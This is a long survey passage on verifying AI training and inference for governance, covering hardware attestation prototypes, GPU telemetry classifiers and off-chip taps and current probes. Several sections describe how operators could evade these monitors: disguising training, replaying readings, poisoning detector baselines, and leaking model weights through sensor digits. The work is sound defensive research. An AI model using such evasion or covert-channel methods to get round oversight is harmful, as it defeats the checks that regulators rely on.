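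Step 2 is the hard one because the software can't assume that data entering the cluster is training data or that data leaving it is the trained model. A prover could encode a forbidden model in a harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster. The software has to look for patterns instead. For example, the weights take part in "all-reduce" operations during training, in which the GPUs combine their results, and they are the main output when the run ends. Baker and colleagues say that confirming the code and the locations of the model and data is an open research problem when the prover may be trying to disguise them.

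The GPU could not do all this alone. It receives compiled programs and blocks of numbers, which don't identify the dataset or the training code that they came from. Only the host handles those directly. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the main host processor could list every chip in the cluster in the certificate, so that a verifier would notice an addition or omission. But the host can't do it alone either, since it may not see the data that GPUs in different servers exchange. Both have to run the required software, because a dishonest host could send a GPU instructions and leave them out of the log. (The protocol also includes measures against a prover that simply hides a certificate.)

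### AICert and the server's security chip

Mithril Security, a start-up that works on confidential computing, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a working prototype called AICert in July 2024. It stores its evidence in the TPM's registers. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, a run goes like this:

1. AICert starts a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Registers 0 to 13 record the software that loads at start-up.
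2. It hashes its own server's certificate into register 15 and the training inputs into register 14.
3. It fine-tunes the model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.
4. It hashes the resulting weights into register 8.
5. It requests a signed copy of all the registers and turns this into a certificate.

Anyone who receives the model can check the signature and the start-up measurements, then compare the hashes of the inputs and weights with the files they have. They no longer need to rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model, but they must trust the cloud provider, which administers the machine and supplies a virtual TPM rather than a physical chip. Trusting the provider is reasonable when a small company rents a server from Microsoft, but this method would not help if the server's owner were the suspect.

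Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that AICert worked only for fine-tuning on Azure with public data, and that no third party had audited it. Support for Azure's confidential GPUs was still planned. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* says the software doesn't slow training but gives no measurements, and it warns users not to rely on AICert in production. It also says AICert doesn't inspect the code or data for hidden dangers, so a model trained on poisoned data could still have a valid certificate.

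Other developers leave the security chip out. *AIBoMGen* (2026), from researchers at Ghent University, describes a training platform that automatically signs a list of each model's datasets and details of its environment. The platform itself is the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust its operator.

### PAL*M and the cost of hashing everything

PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most complete hardware-backed design so far. It is built on an Intel TDX processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, and it uses "property attestation", which lets a verifier learn that something is true of a model or dataset without necessarily seeing either. An earlier system, Laminator, did this for classifiers that ran entirely on a processor.

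In PAL*M, someone sends the server a request with a fresh challenge and the name of an operation, such as fine-tuning. A program in a confidential virtual machine loads the inputs, hashes them, runs the operation with the GPU and hashes the outputs. It puts the hashes and the challenge into the processor's attestation report, along with evidence from the GPU. The processor's signature then covers what the program did as well as which program ran.

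Large datasets complicate this because they don't fit in protected memory. The program reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order, and the host could alter a record at any moment. An ordinary hash of the records in the order read would also change with every shuffle. PAL*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position in the dataset, as it arrives in protected memory. It multiplies the hashes together and keeps only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. In a toy version with the prime 13, records that hash to 5, 7 and 11 give 385, which leaves a remainder of 8 whatever the order. If somebody alters the second record so that it hashes to 6, the remainder is 5. Because each hash covers the record's position, the host can't supply record 12 when the program requests record 7.

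Chantasantitam and colleagues timed each operation with and without the records. Where an operation used a dataset, these figures are for data on disk:

| Operation | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
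| Llama-3.1-8B, single-prompt inference | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

Hashing takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record whatever the operation, so it adds proportionally less time when the GPU does a lot of work on each record. Training on data that fits in memory took only about three seconds longer. For inference, hashing took 27 seconds for a single prompt and 28 for a session of 50 prompts, so nearly all of that time seems to be fixed, presumably spent hashing the 15-gigabyte model.

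These figures leave out the overhead of confidential computing, because the runs without records also took place in a confidential virtual machine. A developer would incur the overhead of both the records and confidential computing. The experiments are also very small by industry standards. The only model that the researchers trained from scratch has 124 million parameters. They leave certificates for training across many machines to future work, which is difficult partly because some of the machines might be corrupt.

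They also used the Tamarin Prover, a tool for analysing security protocols, to confirm that, under their assumptions, an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay a certificate. Those assumptions exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which a server's owner is well placed to attempt.

### Certificates without special hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for trusted hardware, because they let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. They are still far too slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, a small image classifier, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms it surveys.

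*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a faster method, developed to make machine-learning research easier to check. At every training step, software on the trainer's machine records fingerprints of the weights, the training algorithm's internal state and the data. It links these records so that changing one breaks the chain, and it replays a random selection of steps to check that the results match. Fingerprinting the weights takes little compute because it captures only a small random projection of them. A false update that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in a replay.

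On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer cannot copy or forge the behaviour of the deliberately obscured program that signs the records, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer. This assumption may be good enough against a researcher who wants to exaggerate a result, but it would not reassure a government about a rival state. A confidential virtual machine could perhaps do the signing instead.

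### A certificate for one fine-tuning run

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer from the earlier example, fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses, and that a regulator wants evidence of what went into it. Alder uses a server with PAL*M's design. The certificate might contain the following fields, again with invented values:

| Field | Value | What it proves | What it leaves open |
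|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Fine-tuning | The program ran the fine-tuning routine from its fixed list | What else the server did before or afterwards |
| Challenge | 7b12 | The processor signed the report after the regulator chose this number | Any run for which Alder produced no certificate |
| Software image | 2f90 | The virtual machine started from the approved image, which includes the training code | Bugs or back doors in that image |
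| Base model | c3d8 | Training started from exactly these weights | How somebody trained the base model |
| Tokenizer (splits text into tokens) | 61aa | The program used this tokenizer | Little, if the regulator has a copy |
| Training configuration | 0e47 | The program used these settings | The settings themselves, unless Alder discloses them |
| Dataset | 94bf | The program read these records as training data | What the records contain, and the order in which the program used them |
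| Output model | d516 | These weights came out of this run | What the model can do, and whether Alder deploys it |
| GPU evidence | Valid | The GPU was a genuine H100 in confidential mode with approved firmware | Physical tampering with the GPU or its connections |
| Processor's signature | Valid | A genuine Intel processor signed the fields above | Whether anybody has extracted a signing key |

The dataset field is useful only if the regulator has something to compare it with. Alder may not want to hand over its data, but it could let an auditor inspect the records and calculate their hash. If the auditor has only an ordinary hash, PAL*M can produce a separate certificate showing that the ordinary hash and the order-independent one come from the same dataset. This would take a little over three minutes for Alder's data, at the measured 3.65 milliseconds per record.

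Suppose Alder's staff replace 200 records on the disk during the run. The processor still signs the certificate, because the hash correctly reflects what the program read. The regulator discovers the change when it compares the dataset field with the auditor's hash and the two differ.

This certificate avoids the hard step in Baker and colleagues' protocol, because the approved image determines what counts as weights and what counts as data. But Alder can't change the training code without changing the image's hash. Large AI developers rewrite their training code constantly, so a verifier would have to review each new image or find a reliable way to check unfamiliar code automatically.

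### What a certificate for one answer would contain

Inference needs its own certificates, because proof of how a developer trained a model doesn't show that the developer is using that model to answer users. *Beyond Training* defines a per-output certificate as one that ties an answer to the input, the model weights and the protected environment where the model ran. PAL*M implements this by hashing the prompt, model, tokenizer and response, and adding the GPU's evidence. In a chat it also hashes the earlier messages, since they affect the answer.

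If the model's hash in such a certificate were d516, the regulator would know that the answer came from the model in Alder's fine-tuning certificate. Sharif (2026) outlines a longer chain of this sort, from training data through weights and deployment to signed outputs, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

A TPM could also sign such a record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combined the hash of an AI agent's output with a verifier's nonce and put the result in a TPM's signed report, so that an attacker could not substitute a different output and keep a valid report. The experiment used an emulated TPM on one workstation and made-up data, so it shows that the protocol works but not that it's secure on real hardware. The paper also discusses what linking an output to a report proves when a model can give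 different answers to the same prompt. A verifier who repeats the prompt and gets another answer could not treat the difference as proof of cheating.

### Attested inference on the market

*Beyond Training* examined the documentation of the largest providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) as of May 2026. None let customers of its standard model interface check that inference had run in a protected environment, and none issued certificates for complete outputs. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, so that their systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. *Beyond Training* estimates that attested inference is two to three years from wide use and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the technology already exists. It estimates five to ten years for per-output certificates.

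Anthropic has published a design in its *Confidential Inference Paper*, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. But the services customers could already buy came from smaller companies. Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and estimates that such providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass each day through OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many AI providers.

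Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each model runs on one H100 in confidential mode, so far only in the United States. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a program on the customer's side obtains evidence about the processor and GPU before it sends anything. On AMD machines, the program checks the processor's evidence itself and uses NVIDIA's service for the GPU. On Intel machines, it relies on a signed token from Intel Trust Authority. The program then encrypts the prompt so that only the attested environment can decrypt it.

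Customers also need to know that the approved code is harmless. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that Cohere planned to publish all the software that serves the models, so that auditors could confirm it doesn't record or leak data. According to Cohere's documentation, the code is open source, and anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes.

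Every response from Cohere's service comes with an attestation certificate covering the policy, processor, GPU and software. The certificate is good evidence for the customer, who knows which environment received the prompt. It is weaker evidence for a regulator who sees the answer a month later, because Cohere doesn't mention a hash of the prompt or the answer among the certificate's contents. Privacy is the main selling point of these services, so detailed records may worry customers. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* tells companies to keep audit records of attestation and key release but to leave out prompts, responses and model weights. Recording hashes would be a compromise, although somebody could guess a short prompt and check the guess against its hash.

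None of this evidence has a settled format. In August, OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing for AI, announced an open standard called TRACE with AMD, Intel and others. Miller also describes public logs of certificates and code changes, much like those the Trusted Computing Group proposes.

Attested services can still leak or misuse prompts. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and found signs of a breach or misuse. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only attested inference. The approved code can read the prompts, so this doesn't show that the hardware failed.

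## The view that host records and telemetry suffice where the operator is trusted

Certificates for training runs are still mostly prototypes, but cloud companies already keep detailed records of who rents their machines, for how long, and how heavily the hardware is used. Some researchers want to build verification on those records. They trust the cloud provider to keep the records honestly and suspect the tenant instead.

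### Cloud providers as record keepers

The idea has precedents in banking and aviation. Governments make banks check their customers' identities, keep records and block illicit payments, and make airlines verify passengers and deny boarding to some. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a similar role for compute providers, the companies that supply AI developers with large-scale computing power.

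The main attraction is that providers have most of the necessary records already, because they need them for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several. They sort the records into five kinds:

| Record | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can the tenant falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
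| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| Server readings | GPU and memory activity | Some do | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

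Billing records alone can settle some questions. A provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have done by multiplying the GPUs' top speed by the hours of use and a likely rate of utilisation. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that such a run would need around 60,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days, if the GPUs worked at 34% of their top speed. A customer who rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days would have one eighteenth of those GPU-hours. Even at full speed, the rented GPUs could perform only about a sixth of the threshold number of operations, so the provider could use the bill to rule out a reportable run on them.

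A customer could still stay below the limit at each provider by splitting its training between providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that computes as fast as a leading developer would then stand out even if it left before reaching the limit.

Governments have begun to depend on what data centre operators know about their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The US export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting the same chips in third countries. An earlier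 rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes customer identity checks a condition of licences for some chip exports to China.

These rules depend on who the customer is, and a tenant can falsify its identity more easily than anything else. Heim and colleagues suggest using banks' methods for risky clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns a company. Doing this for every cloud customer would be far too expensive, but very few rent enough hardware to train a leading model.

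### Two routes out of the server

Bills show how much computing a customer could have done. To find out whether the customer was training a model or running one, the provider needs GPU readings, which can leave the server through the host or through the BMC. Lenovo's *Management options* lists an NVIDIA command-line tool that works through the host on one Lenovo system, as well as the BMC's web page and Redfish interface.

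NVIDIA's *Architecture* traces the host route for the company's own monitoring software:

1. The driver on the host reads the GPU's counters, which track things like temperature, power and activity.
2. A software library called NVML makes these readings available to other programs.
3. Another NVIDIA program, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), collects them.
4. A monitoring agent, a small program that runs in the background, takes the readings from DCGM, adds information about the host's processor, memory, disk and network, and can send everything to a remote service.

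A management program logs in to the BMC with a username and password and requests readings over the network. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* shows that a DGX B200 server returns each GPU's current power, total energy used, temperature and power limit, as well as the power of the whole server.

Neither route puts a hardware signature on the readings. NVIDIA's example of a BMC reply is plain text with a power figure of 64.342 watts and a temperature of 45.5 °C, which would not prove to an outsider which GPU produced those numbers or when. The password only controls who can request the readings. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent on the host proves its identity with a stored token and sends data over an encrypted connection. That protects the readings from others on the network, but not from the sending machine's administrator. NVIDIA documents a Redfish request for signed measurements from a component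 such as a network card, but power and temperature readings have no equivalent.

Unsigned readings are a minor problem for a cloud provider that collects them from its own servers, because a tenant can change them only by changing what the GPUs do or by exploiting a flaw in the BMC or the host software.

An important exception is a tenant who rents whole GPUs in a virtual machine. The tenant controls the driver and can tamper with it, so the provider has to rely on the BMC, which reports power, energy and temperature but few of the other counters. That may be enough for some purposes. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted scientific computing jobs quite accurately from power draw alone, though nobody in those tests seems to have been trying to hide anything.

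### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that software could probably detect large training runs. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT supercomputer had sorted AI jobs among ten model designs with 95% accuracy. However, researchers had generated most of the data themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

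The most thorough test so far, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026), sampled nine counters once a second: GPU activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction on the link between GPU and host. The counters contain no code, data or model weights. Every NVIDIA data-centre GPU of the past several generations has them, and reading them does not measurably slow a job. By comparison, a detailed profiling method cited in the paper adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time.

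There is a physical reason to expect the method to work, which is that training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Inference passes data through the model once, in the forward direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can move this energy use around but can't avoid it without giving up training. Their argument is limited because a provider sees the energy use but not the amount of text.

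They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, to judge from 30 seconds of readings whether a GPU was training a model. On jobs that it had not seen before, its results were:

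- **Accuracy:** it classified 98.2% of windows correctly.
- **Recall:** it flagged 98.9% of the windows that really were training.
- **False positives:** it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that were not training.

Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99%. The classifier did much worse when trained on only one consumer GPU, so a regulator would need example data from a variety of data-centre chips.

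The training jobs included 421 that the researchers had disguised. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2% on kinds of disguise that were new to it, but it detected only 43% of the jobs with the hardest kind.

### What a flag is worth

A classifier with 98.2% accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows of 30 seconds and only 100 of them are training. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, it would get these results:

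| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other work | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

The classifier finds nearly all the training, but only 99 of its 402 flags, about one in four, are correct. In the study, 97.4% of flags were correct because most of the jobs were training. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common training is among the machines the provider checks.

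Real deployments could do better than one in four, because large training runs last for weeks and a provider can combine many windows. If the error rates were the same for every job, the classifier would flag a training job in about 2,848 of a day's 2,880 windows and an inference job in about 88, so the provider could easily tell them apart. More windows would not help if the errors cluster, since an honest inference job that happens to resemble training might be flagged all day. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted under three minutes on average and used at most eight GPUs, so they don't show whether errors cluster on long jobs across thousands of GPUs.

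Data centres also differ in how often they collect readings. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the manual for one telemetry tool, gives a default interval of ten seconds, which would leave three readings in a 30-second window instead of thirty. A provider can shorten the interval to one second, but would have to store ten times as much data.

The classifier produces a probability, so the user can choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud provider would want to avoid falsely accusing its customers.

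A provider would also be unwise to run the classifier on everyone. Heim and colleagues suggest that it first use billing records to find the few customers with enough hardware to train a leading model, verify their identities and ask them to declare what they are running. The provider then checks each declaration with the classifier, and staff follow up where the result conflicts with the declaration or is uncertain. This would make false alarms a much smaller share of flags. If half of the 10,000 windows came from training, the same error rates would give 4,945 correct flags and 153 false ones, so 97% of flags would be correct. The provider would also know in advance what the customer had said to expect, and most training is legal anyway.

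I find this the most convincing use of telemetry, because no single record has to carry the whole case.

### When the operator is the suspect

Trust in the provider is a matter of degree. A company that rents servers to strangers has little reason to lie for any one of them, though it has more reason to lie for its largest customers, which bring in the most money. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI work is done by or with the largest data-centre companies. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each have one with Anthropic. Some developers run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply there so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal. In that case, however, the billing records, job logs and GPU readings all come from the company under investigation.

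Rahman and Tajdari say that their results don't by themselves carry over to an operator that controls all the software. For that case, they assume that special hardware stops the operator from switching off the readings, altering the counter values or feeding invented ones to the monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, explain that an operator could otherwise report readings it never took, or replay those from a permitted job while a hidden one runs, and no improvement to the classifier would reveal it. They measure a GPU's current with an external sensor instead, while Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for measurements that work without trust in either the host or the GPU.

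For the built-in counters to be good evidence against an operator, Rahman and Tajdari say a server would need three additions. The nearest thing on the market is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, and it falls short on all three:

| Addition | What it would involve | What Fleet Intelligence has |
|---|---|---|
| A protected path for reading the counters | The monitor gets its values from verified GPU firmware or a protected area that the operator can't alter | The agent reads them through the driver and DCGM on the host |
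| Signed readings | A key in the hardware signs the readings together with a nonce, so that nobody can substitute or replay them | The agent logs in with a token; the GPU signs measurements of its configuration but not the telemetry |
| Verified monitoring software | Secure boot and attestation cover the monitor and the classifier | The agent's source code is public, but the operator installs it and can stop it |

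The service does offer one piece of signed evidence, a report from each GPU that NVIDIA says its attestation service checks daily or on demand. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper generation, for which the service provides only telemetry. A regulator would want this check even if the firmware signed its readings, because it would first have to know that the firmware was genuine. NVIDIA would still have to make the firmware sign the readings.

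NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence to help customers keep their GPUs busy and healthy, and its other features reflect that. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that the customer assigns each machine to a location, so the dashboard shows only the customer's label. NVIDIA keeps the data for a year by default, which could help an investigator, but the customer can change the period. When it announced the service, NVIDIA stressed that customers choose whether to install it and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking or kill switches. Buyers in other countries may well want that assurance, and it would make any compulsory version harder to sell.

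*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs for metering computation on the chip. It judges that reusing existing counters is the cheapest but the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. It recommends using existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where providers cooperate. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the stronger designs, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

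## The view that evidence should be collected outside the server

Some researchers would rather not wait for new chips, and want the verifier to monitor the server from outside with its own devices. They assume that everything in the server is hostile. A 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, develops this idea most fully.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government acting together with all its companies, and the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's model weights, code and data. Under these assumptions, neither side can rely on a single chain of trust, such as the one from a GPU's report to NVIDIA's root certificate. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments,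 "let alone their own governments".

Taking the chips apart wouldn't prove that they can be trusted. Researchers have built a hardware back door by altering only the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts, and Cankaya calls this nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

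An AI server runs dozens of pieces of firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the company's own researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware. A verifier who trusts none of this firmware needs no reference values for it.

### On-chip and off-chip evidence

Attestation and GPU counters are on-chip evidence, produced by the hardware doing the computing or by a security chip beside it. Off-chip evidence comes from separate devices that observe the server's traffic, electricity use or response speed.

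On-chip evidence can be more detailed, but both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and nobody can patch a back door in silicon after delivery. With off-chip evidence, each side can build its own devices and fit them to existing data centres. Cankaya wants the devices to be ready in weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1%. But a device records only what passes it, so somebody has to make sure that nothing goes around it.

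### One request through Cankaya's system

Cankaya's system draws a perimeter around a pod, a group of up to a few hundred GPUs with their hosts, and leaves the pod one connection to the outside. A network tap on that connection copies or hashes the traffic passing through it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question and gets a 400-token answer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an earlier design that Cankaya worked on, estimates that each token is sent with about 200 bytes of overhead, so the answer takes up roughly 80 kilobytes. Suppose also that the two governments agree on one hash per megabyte of traffic (Cankaya leaves the real figure open).

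1. The question enters the pod through the tapped link, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes everything that passes, including file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' data, so the answer shares a hash with unrelated traffic.
2. The tap sends the hash to the verifier along an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the prover an identical copy. The tap adds no timestamp, because it could hide information in the last digits. Each side notes the arrival time for itself.
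3. The prover recomputes the hash from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent the verifier nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each stretch of hashes contains.
4. Months later, the verifier picks this hash at random and sends a challenge, over a one-way link, into an auditing environment. This is a small group of computers, perhaps only three racks, inside the prover's own building.
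5. The prover supplies the megabyte of traffic, the matching part of the manifest, and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the exact weights, the GPU model, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch.
6. The prover, the verifier and a third party have each provided some of the computers in the auditing environment. Each party's machines check the traffic against the hash, reassemble the question and the answer, and run the model again.
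7. The machines then check whatever the agreement requires, for instance that the model is on an approved list and that the answer did not serve a forbidden use.
8. The three groups of machines compare their verdicts, and a result leaves only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the challenged hash.

A missing megabyte, or one that doesn't match its hash, counts as an outright failure by the prover. If the model gives a different answer on the second run, the prover may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the three groups disagree. They would need to cap how often the groups can disagree, because a malicious machine could leak one bit each time by disagreeing on purpose.

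Running a large model again takes fast chips, which the verifier has no more reason to trust here than anywhere else. Cankaya therefore splits the work between an ordinary GPU and a very simple computer that the verifier trusts. The simple computer sends the GPU the question but withholds the prover's claimed answer so that the GPU can't copy it, then compares the two answers.

The parts that both sides must trust contain no digital logic. The simplest optical splitter is made of glass fibres with their cores fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

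Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the auditing environment. They are too slow to cover everything, but they only have to cover the sample. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU fleet, could prove nearly 11,000 requests a day.

### What becomes of the host and the management network

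The prover can run any software on the host. It may use the host's logs to write the manifest, but the logs are no longer evidence in their own right, because the verifier believes the manifest only where the second run confirms it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that a tap at the boundary doesn't directly prevent hidden work inside the cluster. The tap makes it hard to get the results of that work out.

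The host still complicates verification. Its operating system divides data into packets differently each time, so the prover has to store the traffic as sent or install special networking software that always divides data the same way. Much of the traffic on the link is also unrelated to training or inference, and Cankaya leaves open how much of it the prover could be made to explain.

Cankaya's paper doesn't mention BMCs, but its central premise covers them: the prover must have no way to communicate with a pod except across the tapped link. An ordinary management network breaks that rule. According to Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, a BMC has either its own Ethernet port or a port that it shares with the host. Traffic through a shared port would cross the tap anyway. A BMC with its own port needs one of the following arrangements:

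- **No connection.** The operator unplugs the management port and sends staff to the rack for every repair.
- **A closed network.** The management network stays entirely inside the perimeter, and administrators work from a guarded room there.
- **A second tap.** BMC traffic may leave the perimeter, but a tap hashes all of it and the prover stores it.

The second tap would suit operators best, but BMC traffic is hard to audit. Firmware files and disk images are easy enough, because the prover can store them and produce them later. Redfish sessions usually run over an encrypted connection, so the prover would also have to keep the session keys, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that a prover who chooses those keys freely could hide messages in them. Sensor readings are the hardest to audit, because rerunning a model cannot reproduce a chip's temperature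 at a particular time. The same paper leaves limits on temperature, fan-speed and power figures to the rules of the agreement.

A rough calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose a 200,000-GPU cluster has 25,000 servers and each BMC sends 50 readings every ten seconds. If the prover can choose the last three digits of each reading, which is about 10 bits, each server could leak 50 bits per second. The whole cluster could leak 1.25 million bits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about 74 days. If each BMC instead sent five readings an hour, each rounded to one of eight levels, leaking the same model would take more than 2,000 years. Detailed telemetry, which is useful when the verifier trusts the operator, would therefore have to stay inside the building.

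### Measuring the current that a GPU draws

A verifier can measure power directly instead of relying on the BMC. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second. In this setup, the operator controls the GPU's software but can't touch the probe.

Earlier studies trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and forbidden workloads. By Kimpson's account, Gargiulo and Kulp's current-based classifier was 97% accurate on kinds of model it had not seen, but one disguise cut its detection rate to between 48% and 88%, and a second test restored it to at least 98%. Kimpson instead tried a signature check, which needs no examples of training workloads. The operator declares what the GPU will do, the verifier records the current while the GPU does it,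 and a program then flags anything that looks different from the recordings.

The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The program scored how much each five-second window differed from the declared work, and raised an alarm when the scores of three out of five consecutive windows exceeded a threshold set from separate recordings. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings and tried five ways of disguising training, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every disguise. In a continuous test on a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

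The false alarm rate is weak evidence because nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The test included less than half an hour of text generation, which produced no false alarms but is too little data to rule out a rate as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

The method also depends heavily on the recordings of declared work, as Kimpson showed by altering them:

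| Recordings used to learn the declared work | Recordings used to set the threshold | Hidden training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, generating text, idle | Generating text, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One, during idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text | An alarm was usually already on | Almost constant during idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text, idle | All 188 episodes missed | None |

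The fault in the second row is a nuisance, but the verifier would notice it at once. The fault in the third row is dangerous because the monitor appears to work perfectly. The verifier could expose it by running some ordinary training as a test, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training.

A dishonest operator could also mix training into the recordings that set the threshold, which is harder to spot. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 28 minutes of recordings. The program then missed all of the best-hidden training run but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so the verifier's test would have found nothing wrong. To prevent this, a verifier would have to witness the recordings and know what the GPU was doing at the time, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

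Kimpson's experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. It also left out the disguise that had troubled earlier classifiers most. When the detector relied on recordings from a single session, it wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days. A company that runs dozens of models would have to declare and record every kind of work.

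### Timing the GPU's answers

A verifier can also send the GPU a problem and time the answer. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues set out four combinations of trusted and untrusted host and GPU:

| Host | GPU | What timing tests could add |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | Signs that the GPU is busy or has moved data out of its memory, where ordinary attestation fails |
| Runs in a protected environment | Untrusted | The host can create random challenges and log the answers, but can't confirm what the GPU does |
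| In confidential mode | In confidential mode | Some information about how heavily the GPU is used, which this mode doesn't guarantee |
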